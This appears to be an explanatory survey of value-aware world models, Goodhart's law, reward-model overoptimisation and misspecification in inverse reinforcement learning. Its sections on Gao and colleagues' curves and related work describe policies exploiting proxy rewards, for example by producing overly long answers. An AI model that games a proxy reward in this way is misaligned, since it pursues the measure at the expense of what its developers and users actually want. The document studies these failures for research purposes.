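Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10 with equal probability, so it is worth 5 on average. A correct stochastic model has a value-aware loss of 0. The sampled loss adds the variance of the model's predicted values, which is 25, and a constant 25 from the environment's own randomness, for a total of 50. A wrong model that always predicts a state worth 1 has a value-aware loss of 16 and no variance in its predictions, so its sampled loss is 16 + 25 = 41. If the model class contains only these two models, training selects the wrong one. A planner using it would choose a safe alternative worth 3 over the action and receive 2 less on average.

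Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss uncalibrated, because a model can minimise it without minimising the loss that matters. They correct it by drawing at least two next states from the model, estimating the variance of those states' values, and subtracting that variance from the loss. The correct model then scores 25 and the wrong one 41.

A second problem affects agents that, like MuZero, train the value function with the same loss. Even with a perfect stochastic model, training will sometimes pair an imagined state worth 10 with a recorded state worth 0. This pulls both estimates towards 5, so a planner can't tell the states apart. Subtracting the variance does not fully solve this, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend learning the value function separately, from real states.

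A deterministic model, like the one in the original MuZero, always predicts the same next state from a given state and action, so neither problem arises. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic latent model can give the right expected values one step ahead in a random environment. In the example, it would predict a latent state worth 5, even though no state with that value ever follows.

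In tests on small random worlds, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where the world was nearly deterministic. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved control of simulated humanoid figures but made less difference for simulated dogs. The humanoid tasks needed an additional loss term that trains the model to predict the next latent state. Without it, performance was trivial. Training on value alone was therefore not enough in the harder cases, at least with these networks.

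### New goals and the case for predicting observations

A model that stores only what matters for one goal may be useless for another. If the agent in the ball example later has to stand in the cloud's shadow, its ball model cannot help. In Grimm and colleagues' theory, the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the set of policies and functions grows, and for all policies and all functions only the true model remains. An agent that must be ready for any goal therefore gains nothing from value equivalence.

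The same problem occurs in a milder form within a single task as the policy improves. A model fitted to the values of a poor early policy may give inaccurate values for a better one, so Farahmand's method refits the model in every round.

Wei and colleagues note that learning from one-step transitions is optimal from a Bayesian point of view, because those transitions contain all the information that both the model and the policy need. But the agent would then have to plan with its full uncertainty about the model, which is generally intractable.

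The best practical evidence comes from Dreamer, a series of agents whose world models do learn to predict what the agent will see. The policy then trains on experience simulated by the model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) report that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded data, without playing the game during training. The task requires choosing more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions in a row from raw images.

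Dreamer 4 is a counterexample to the claim that models trained to predict observations cannot support long and complicated behaviour. Predicting observations also lets a model learn from unlabelled video, an advantage that has little to do with accuracy. Dreamer 4 gained most of its knowledge from varied unlabelled videos and needed only a small amount of data that recorded the player's actions. A model that predicts images can use every frame of a video as a training target even when the video has no rewards, whereas MuZero's reward and value predictions would have no target.

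Dreamer 4 and MuZero differ in much more than their losses, so the result does not show which loss is better for a given model and dataset. A large video model may also have enough capacity to represent both the cloud and the ball, with no trade-off between them.

### Planning with an inaccurate simulator

Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, made a more direct comparison. Their agent learns from recorded data to reach any goal state that someone specifies, so it has to cope with many goals and not just one. The records provide the value targets. If the agent loses 1 per step until it arrives, a state that lies d steps before the goal in a recorded run has the value

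−(1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this value is about −9.6 for a goal 10 steps away and −63.4 for one 100 steps away. Any later state in a run can serve as the goal, so a single run supplies targets for many goals. The world model learns only to produce latent states from which a value network can predict the correct value. This partly answers the objection about new goals, because the training covers a family of value functions.

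On 17 datasets with direct information about the state, VPFlow reached the goal in 63.2 per cent of trials, compared with 32.9 per cent for the best of the competing agents without a world model. On 13 image datasets, the figures were 37.6 and 27.5 per cent, but VPFlow did worse than the best of these agents on two of the four groups of image tasks.

Hu and Xu then trained the same networks to predict the next latent state instead of the value. The prediction error fell by a factor of between ten and a hundred million on the four datasets they examined, but the success rate did not improve on any of them. It dropped from 78.4 to 28.0 per cent on a dataset that involved manipulating several objects, and from 79.2 per cent to zero on one in which a robot moves a cube.

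The cube result is weaker evidence than it seems because the encoder had collapsed, giving nearly the same latent state to every image, which made the next state trivial to predict. Designers of state-predicting models normally add loss terms to prevent this, but Hu and Xu did not.

They also tested three published planners that use latent world models, and all three scored zero on 12 of the 13 image datasets. Cheung and He's planner used the same design as one of them, LeWorldModel, and succeeded in more than 90 per cent of PushT trials, so planning with such models can work very well on one task and fail completely on others.

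How the planner searched mattered as much as the loss. VPFlow includes a policy network that turns random noise into a short sequence of actions like those in the data. The planner can search over the noise, so that every candidate sequence resembles recorded behaviour, or over the actions directly.

| How the agent chooses its actions | Average success on all 30 datasets |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, no search | 28.0% |
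| Cross-entropy search over actions | 10.0% |
| Cross-entropy search over the noise | 40.2% |
| VPFlow's own search over the noise | 52.1% |

Planning by searching over actions made the agent less successful than not planning. Hu and Xu attribute this to action sequences unlike anything in the data, which got undeservedly high scores.

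## The case for limiting how far a proxy is optimised

Hu and Xu's planner helped only when its search was limited to action sequences like those in the data. Some researchers conclude from such results that the optimiser should be restrained, by letting it choose among fewer options, keeping it close to familiar behaviour, or stopping it early. They argue that better data, richer models and decision-aware training can shrink a proxy's errors or move them to where they do less harm, but that some error always remains and a strong optimiser tends to find it.

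### Goodhart's law and its forms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional form, choosing options for their high proxy scores also selects for errors that raise those scores. The optimizer's curse is an example. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable because every inexact measure has errors.

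In the extremal form, options with extreme scores differ from the ordinary ones where people observed the link between proxy and goal. The model may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a relationship that bends only outside the usual range. Or the world may work differently at the extremes. For example, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its readings no longer relate to storm damage in the usual way.

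The other two forms are causal and adversarial. In the causal form, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. In the adversarial form, other people exploit the measure for their own ends, as when people supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

### Why the tails decide

The simplest mathematical model is

proxy score = goal + discrepancy

If the goal and the discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, Smith and Winkler's shrinkage formula gives the average value of the goal at each proxy score. This average rises by a fixed fraction of any increase in the score, so a higher-scoring option is still better on average and there is no reason to stop optimising.

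*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that this conclusion depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. In a made-up example, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its average without selection is 0.5. The discrepancy has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every row, and only the shape of its distribution changes.

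| Shape of the discrepancy | Average goal at score 1.2 | At score 2 | At score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exponential | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Power law (density proportional to 1/x⁴) | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

To reach a score of s, a perfect option (goal 1) needs a discrepancy of s − 1, while a worthless one (goal 0) needs a discrepancy of s. If f is the density of the discrepancy, perfect options outnumber worthless ones at that score by a factor of f(s − 1)/f(s). For the normal distribution, this ratio grows without limit as s rises, so harder selection keeps favouring better options. For the exponential, it is about 22,000 at every score above 1, so selecting harder beyond that point makes no difference. For the power law, it is (s/(s − 1))⁴, which is 16 at a score of 2 but only 1.5 at a score of 10. The average goal under the power law peaks at about 0.94,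 near a score of 1.12, and then falls back towards 0.5.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless, as in the exponential row, and strong when it is harmful, as in the power-law row. Heavy tails in the goal have the opposite effect. If both quantities follow power laws but the goal has the heavier tail, the highest scores come mainly from excellent options, and the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

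They also offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed discrepancies. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, selection may do harm when it keeps a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1). That threshold is nearly half of the options with a correlation of 0.9, and 14 per cent with 0.99. Almost any search keeps a smaller fraction. But the rule fits only some cases, so a developer can't decide when to stop from the correlation alone. In one of their examples, where the goal also followed a power law, harm began only when selection kept about one option in four million.

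### When the error depends on the goal

These results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, which is often unrealistic. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worst case in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, but has its heaviest tail where the goal value is lowest. The highest proxy scores then come from very bad options, and the average goal value falls without limit as the proxy score rises.

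El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true value of only 986, while the best setting had a true value of 56,539. This toy model shows how a feedback loop can make the highest-scoring setting a poor choice even when the proxy correlates well with the goal, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present it as evidence about real platforms.

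*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines dependence between the goal and the discrepancy more systematically. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more, the average goal still rises in proportion to the proxy score, however they are correlated. The slope is the covariance of goal and proxy divided by the variance of the proxy, as in an ordinary regression, so it can be negative only if goal and proxy were negatively correlated to begin with. The paper calls the case where the goal varies more benign, because the goal keeps improving even as its correlation with the proxy among top options shrinks to zero.

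Their heavy-tailed example is much worse. The goal is positive and averages 1, and a large discrepancy is likely only when the goal is close to zero. Among options whose discrepancy exceeds x, the average goal is

(η/x)^(b − 1)

where η is the smallest possible discrepancy and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and x = 10, the average goal is 0.01 if b is 3 and 0.001 if b is 4. So a lighter tail makes the goal collapse faster as the score rises, the reverse of what happens under independence.

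This reversal matters less than it seems, because the same expression gives the share of options whose discrepancy exceeds x. Keeping the top 1 per cent of options gives an average goal value of about 0.01, whatever the shape of the tail. When the share kept is fixed, the harm in this example comes entirely from the link between large errors and poor outcomes.

### How a policy turns away from the true reward

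As a reinforcement learning agent gradually improves its policy on a proxy reward, its true reward can rise and then fall, even if the proxy has no random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this geometrically for Markov decision processes. These are the standard model of sequential choice, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

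A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. A reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of frequencies, and maximising reward means moving as far as possible in that direction. The environment limits how often the agent can be in each state, so the achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces.

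A tutoring example has the same geometry in two dimensions. A tutor has one hour to divide between exam technique, x, and understanding, y, so x + y can be at most 1. Suppose that

exam score = 2x + y

learning = x + 2y

Starting from zero, the fastest way to raise the exam score is to add two minutes of technique for every minute of understanding. The hour is full at x = 2/3 and y = 1/3, where the exam score is 1.67 and learning is 1.33. After that, the score can rise only if the tutor moves time from understanding to technique. When technique fills the whole hour, the score is 2 but learning has fallen to 1.

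If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction raises both. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn, and it may turn away from the true reward. The path meets more faces as optimisation continues, so this risk grows.

The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. The agent stops as soon as

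gain in proxy reward per unit of movement < sin(θ) × steepest possible gain

In the tutoring example, the angle is about 37 degrees, its sine is 0.6, and the steepest possible gain is √5, or about 2.24, so the threshold is 1.34. The gain along the boundary is only 0.71, so the tutor stops when the hour is full, just before learning starts to fall. If the tutor knew that the true goal lay within 15 degrees of the exam score, the threshold would be 0.58. The tutor would then be right to continue, because moving along the boundary still improves every goal that close to the score.

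As long as θ is an upper limit, the true reward cannot fall before the agent stops. If the proxy's gain per unit of movement also never increases during training, the stopping point has the highest worst-case reward of any policy along the path. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to approximately satisfy this second condition.

They tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and decision trees, with randomly drawn rewards. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 tests, further optimisation eventually reduced the true reward. The rule prevented this every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses so much because it stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle would begin to fall, even if almost all the others would keep rising. Tests with random rewards are also weak evidence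 of how often a carefully designed proxy would fail.

### Curves for reward models

Developers of language models often limit optimisation by restricting the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as this divergence grows. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of answers. They could then optimise against a proxy and measure the gold score.

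They compared two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n draws n answers from an unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gains in gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

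where a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The formula for best-of-n passed a demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose it using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so

best d = a/(2b), and highest gain = a²/(4b)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b × log d − b, so

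best d = e^(a/b − 1), and highest gain = b × e^(a/b − 1)

Optimising beyond these points is overoptimisation. The whole gain is lost when d reaches twice its best value with best-of-n, or e (about 2.7) times its best value with reinforcement learning.

With made-up constants a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. The gain is 1.16 with 60,000 answers and 0.90 with only 10. Drawing about forty times too many answers reduces the gain much less here than stopping far too soon, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

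Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart effects, which reduce a. They attribute the gold score's eventual decline, governed by b, mostly to extremal Goodhart effects. As an example of an extremal effect, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in its training data.

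Adding a penalty on KL divergence to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty made training settle earlier, so it acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

### How the budget should grow with the data

These curves left open how far to optimise against a reward model trained on a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, propose a law for the true gain:

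gain grows like √min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows.

The law follows from treating the task as a choice among random draws. The best of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean when n is large. A budget of K pays for a choice among roughly e^K responses, which limits the gain to σ√(2K). The data impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only a fraction p of those may be relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the quality of any other response. Together these limits give

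gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy for which the gain is within a factor of about √2 of this bound when p is fixed and M and K are large. The law holds for noisy comparisons too, but with different constants.

Suppose that p is 0.01 and M is 300,000. The gain can't exceed about 4.2σ, however large the budget. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit only to about 4.7σ, so the returns from more data diminish steeply. Aouad and colleagues advise setting K near log(pM), which is 8 here. A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Each tenfold increase in data justifies adding 2.3 to K. Nobody knows p exactly, but a tenfold error in it also shifts K by only 2.3.

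The theorem explains why gains level off but not why they fall. Its proxy equals the average true reward of each response given the data, and optimising such a proxy further neither helps nor harms. A real reward model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar responses, so exceeding the budget may also make the outcome worse.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the true scores. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, using best-of-n and a second method that gives more weight to responses with higher proxy scores. The peak true gain closely followed the square root of log M, which explained 97 to 99 per cent of its variation with noise-free comparisons and about 95 to 96 per cent with noisy ones.

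This is strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to M explained only 57 per cent of the variation and one proportional to √M explained 80 per cent. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. Log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy data, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies without noise.

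The fits also don't test the advice about K. For each amount of data, the researchers found the peak by looking at the true scores, which a developer normally can't do.

### Lost gains and unknown stopping points

Limits have a cost whenever the proxy could still have improved the outcome. The early-stopping rule gave up a tenth or more of the reward on average, and with normal errors any early stop leaves real gains behind. Collecting new data may be better than stopping. Gao and colleagues consider dividing a total distance d into k equal rounds and training a new reward model before each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the gain from reinforcement learning becomes

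k × (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)) = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

The extra b × d × log k comes from always staying close to the latest data. The formula must fail for very large k, and adding rounds does not remove the regressional loss.

Setting a limit in advance is also hard, because each rule depends on something the developer can't observe directly: the tail of the discrepancy, the angle θ, the constants a and b, or the fraction p. A small error in one of these can change the limit a lot. On the reinforcement learning curve with a = 1, the best KL divergence is about 7.4 if b is 0.5, but about 20 if b is 0.4. If a developer underestimates θ, the early-stopping rule may allow as much harm as unlimited optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from occasional expert judgements of the true reward, which is practical only where experts can judge the results.

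The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, considers the simpler policy of optimising a proxy until things get worse, then stopping and looking for a better one. This requires knowing only whether the value of the true goal is rising or falling, not the exact value. Even that can be hard to know, because the harm may appear late, or something unrelated may be making things worse while the optimisation helps.

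### Does optimising a proxy always end badly?

The tests in random environments suggest that optimising a proxy usually doesn't lower the true reward, which fell in fewer than a fifth of them. A 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell seems to support a more pessimistic view. In the model, the world has several valuable features, improving any of them uses up resources, and the proxy leaves some of them out. An optimiser that maximises the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its minimum, because lowering those features frees resources for the ones the proxy counts.

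Neth accepts this theorem but disputes the condition, compactness, under which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that true value must eventually collapse. Compactness means roughly that no feature can rise or fall without bound while the world stays within the available resources and above a given level of value. It guarantees a severe loss only if some omitted feature can fall far enough.

In Neth's example, the features are happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative, and resource limits keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. True value is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. Maximising the proxy gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, so true value is 4.25. Although compactness holds in both cases, this lowers true value from 6 if the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, but raises it from 4 if the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2.

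The condition is also too strict, because it excludes every measure of value with a lower limit. A proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some feature omitted from the proxy is now above its minimum, and that every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, optimising the proxy completely must make the world worse than it is now. The condition holds for the world that starts at 3 and 3, but not for the one that starts at 2 and 2. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, holds for both, but implies only that optimising the proxy never leads to the best possible world.

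These results describe the end point of optimisation, not when the damage begins, so the proxy could help for a long time first. They also assume that the optimiser can trade one feature for another. If every available way of increasing happiness also increases beauty, omitting beauty from the proxy does no harm until a more capable optimiser finds a way to increase happiness without increasing beauty.

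### Choosing a yardstick for the limit

Limiting optimisation also requires a way to measure it. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. A small, well-aimed change in a model's behaviour may affect its reward greatly, even though a much larger change may not affect it at all.

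OpenAI and Anthropic are debating a similar problem over limits on AI capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing shared safety standards on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure in such standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own figures. Kaplan values prediction loss as a research tool but argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved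 about half as fast as the best open-weight models (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

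## The case that fitting observed behaviour does not reveal the goal

Every rule for when to stop optimising a proxy requires knowing, at least roughly, how well the true goal is being met. If the goal is to give people what they want, no instrument measures that, so researchers usually infer what people want from what they do. Some researchers warn that a model can predict this behaviour very well and still be wrong about the preferences behind it.

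### Good predictions from wrong hidden quantities

Jacob Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that machine learning is very good at matching signals that appear in the data, such as image labels. It gives weaker assurance about latent variables, quantities that a model uses to explain the data but nobody observes. Natural scientists have the same difficulty. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, give the examples of the Sun's interior and the dark matter around the Milky Way, which astronomers can only infer.

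Economists often describe a purchase as a chain with a latent variable in the middle:

facts about the shopper and product x → utility z → purchase y

The records contain x and the purchases y, but never the utilities z. If the model class contains the true model, fitting the purchases well also gives the right distribution of utilities, given enough data and some technical conditions. If it doesn't, the fitted z is whatever helps to predict y. Steinhardt calls it a "notational sleight of hand" to treat z as the shopper's real utility just because the analyst gave it that name.

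One of Steinhardt's examples concerns drinks sold on days when nobody recorded the temperature. Suppose shoppers choose a cold drink over a hot one 90 per cent of the time on warm days and 10 per cent on cool days, and half the days are warm. Cold drinks then make up half of all sales, so a standard choice model gives hot and cold drinks equal utility. The model forecasts average sales correctly, but a company that used these utilities to stock a shop in a hot country would fill half the shelves with hot drinks, which only a tenth of shoppers there would buy. If the warm days in the records fell at weekends, an analyst might instead conclude that weekend shoppers like cold drinks.

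### Alice puts off writing a paper

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how people turn preferences into actions. The usual assumption is that people choose the best action, apart from random slips.

Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways such a model can be wrong about a person. For example, it may include actions the person could not take, leave out a long-term plan, or assume knowledge the person lacked. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an analyst who assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk.

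Their most detailed example involves a bias that the model leaves out. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it gives her a reward R, minus 1 for the tedium and a tiny amount for each day of delay. Alice writes it on the ninth day, whereas a rational person would write it on the first day if R were clearly above 1 and would never write it if R were below 1.

Made-up numbers show how this can happen even though she values the paper highly. Let R be 2.5, arriving the day after she writes, and ignore the tiny cost of delay. Suppose that Alice discounts hyperbolically, which means that her impatience is strongest over short delays. In this example she divides any cost or reward that lies d days away by 1 + d. On each of the first eight days she compares

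writing today = −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25

writing tomorrow = −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33

She therefore waits, expecting to write the next day. On the ninth day, the alternative to writing is getting nothing, so she writes.

Now suppose an analyst assumes that Alice is rational but makes the wrong choice on 10 per cent of days. Each day of waiting then has a probability of 0.1 if R is above 1, because waiting is a mistake, and 0.9 if R is below 1, because waiting is correct. Each day of waiting therefore multiplies by 9 the odds that she doesn't care about the paper. After six days, an analyst who started with even odds would put them at 9⁶, or about 531,000 to 1. The theory that she doesn't care also correctly predicts eight of her nine choices.

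Steinhardt and Evans ran a similar inference on a computer, with the amount of random error unknown. After six days, the rational model assigned a very high probability to R being too small to make writing worthwhile. When Alice finally wrote the paper, the model fitted the whole sequence with a high level of random error, and its estimate of R ended only slightly above where it had started. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

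### Using the inferred preference somewhere new

The mistake about Alice does no harm while an observer only predicts whether she will wait, because both explanations give the same answer for the first eight days. But suppose a friend invites her on the morning of the ninth day to an outing she would value at 1, and a program that manages her calendar has to reply. If R is below 1, the paper isn't worth writing, so the program accepts. The paper would actually have brought her 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the decision loss is 0.5.

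Longer plans make mistakes about a person's goal harder to detect. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days. An analyst who knows the goal but slightly misunderstands the plan, and so gets two days wrong, will have a worse score. If a shortcut to the goal then becomes available, the theory that the person enjoys boring tasks will wrongly predict that they keep doing the task.

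Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to object that a model with the right goal should better predict finer details, such as which topics a student revises before an exam. But they point to a contrary precedent in language modelling. Linguistic theory suggested that models built on the tree structure of grammar would predict text best, yet the most successful models at the time treated text essentially as a sequence of words.

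Steinhardt's partial remedy is to judge a model by its predictions in many counterfactual situations, including ones that the data don't cover. In Alice's case, this would rule out the theory that she doesn't care, which wrongly predicts that she would not write the paper if her deadline were the first day. Often nobody can run such an experiment, though, and Steinhardt admits that it is unclear how to train a model for situations that nobody observes.

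Even unlimited experiments might not reveal what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations. Someone who understands addiction may still think that he doesn't value it, and that an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. People who define preferences by choices would reject this argument, because it assumes that Bob has values his choices don't show. The Alice example does not depend on that assumption, because her choice under a shorter deadline would show how much she cares.

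### Which errors a behavioural model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask exactly how wrong a behavioural model can be before it leads to the wrong reward function. They treat a behavioural model f as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The person has a true reward R but acts according to a different rule, g. With unlimited data, the learning algorithm knows the person's policy g(R) and returns some reward R̂ for which

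f(R̂) = g(R)

The model f is robust to misspecification with g if, for every R, each R̂ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R. The full definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g can, and that f leads to a reward equivalent to R when f is correct.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R̂ and R to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The stronger standard matters because an optimiser often fails to find the best policy.

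The paper applies these standards to the three most common behavioural models. The optimality model assumes that people always take an optimal action. Boltzmann rationality makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the highest long-run reward available after that action and β measures how consistently the person chooses well. The maximum causal entropy model assumes that people maximise reward plus α times the randomness of their choices.

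| Behavioural model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong α |

For example, suppose three routes are worth 3, 2 and 0 to a commuter, who takes the best route 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 will estimate that the best route is worth log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1, more than each of the others. This estimate identifies the best route correctly but rates the other two as equal. If the best route closes, a planner that relies on these estimates has no reason to prefer the route worth 2 to the one worth 0. A wrong β would not cause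 this error, because it only multiplies all the differences by the same number.

The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, which is useful when people slip at random, but it does not account for Alice, who takes the worse action on eight days out of nine.

### A discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.90

None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the dynamics, which are the probabilities that an action leads to each next state. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor need not lead to a nearly correct reward. In 2023 they had presumed that it would.

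The explanation uses a choice between a direct route and a detour with two steps. Let the direct route be worth 1. Under reward A, both steps of the detour pay 0. Under reward B, the first step costs 180 and the second pays 200. With a discount factor of 0.90, the detour under B is worth

−180 + 0.90 × 200 = 0

which is the same as under A. A person with this discount factor therefore behaves identically under A and B, and no record of that behaviour can tell an observer which reward is the true one. With a discount factor of 0.91, the detour under B is worth

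−180 + 0.91 × 200 = 2

so it beats the direct route, while under A it is still worth 0. An algorithm that wrongly assumes 0.91 must return the same answer for both people, although their rewards now rank the routes in opposite orders.

An incorrect model of the dynamics causes the same problem. A gamble that pays 100 or −100 with equal probability is worth 0 on average, the same as doing nothing. If the planner assumes a 51 per cent chance of winning, the gamble's estimated value is 2.

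Skalse and Abate measure such errors with a distance between two rewards, which is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. They prove that none of the three models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if there is any error, however small, in the discount factor or the dynamics. For the discount factor, the proof only requires that actions can affect what happens next.

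Even with a correct behavioural model, an inferred reward can be unsafe to use in a different environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the dynamics or discount factor differ at all between two environments, behaviour in one is always compatible with rewards that rank policies in essentially opposite orders in the other.

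These are worst-case results. In the route example, large amounts have to cancel almost exactly, and an algorithm that prefers simple rewards would choose A. But large costs followed by larger gains are common, as when someone pays for a degree. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the set of possible rewards could avoid some of the failures. For example, if only one transition can carry a reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm. But the analyst must then be sure that the true reward belongs to that set.

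The distance can also overstate the harm. A person who slightly prefers tea to coffee behaves almost exactly like one who slightly prefers coffee. A tiny error in the recorded behaviour can therefore reverse the inferred preference and give a distance of 1, even though the person would lose little from getting the wrong drink. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which misspecified models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that inference usually fails.

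### Adding people's biases to the model

An obvious reply is to build a better model of behaviour. Researchers have added hyperbolic discounting and attitudes to risk to these models, and allowing for hyperbolic discounting prevented the false conclusion about Alice. One commenter on Steinhardt's essay argued that a capable enough system would keep trying new kinds of model until it found one that fitted, as a scientist does. Other researchers have tried to learn people's biases from data, though according to Skalse and Abate, a 2019 study that learned the biases and the reward in separate steps ran into serious practical difficulties.

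The trouble is that different pairs of preferences and biases can produce exactly the same behaviour. In the Boltzmann model,

e^(β × Q) = e^((−β) × (−Q))

Suppose one person values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, with a β of 2. They choose tea about 88 per cent of the time. Someone with the opposite values and a β of −2, who tends to choose whatever they like less, also chooses tea at that rate. So does a person with no preference and a fixed habit of taking tea 88 per cent of the time. Reversing the signs of both the values and β leaves every choice probability unchanged for any set of options, so further choice experiments cannot distinguish the first two people.

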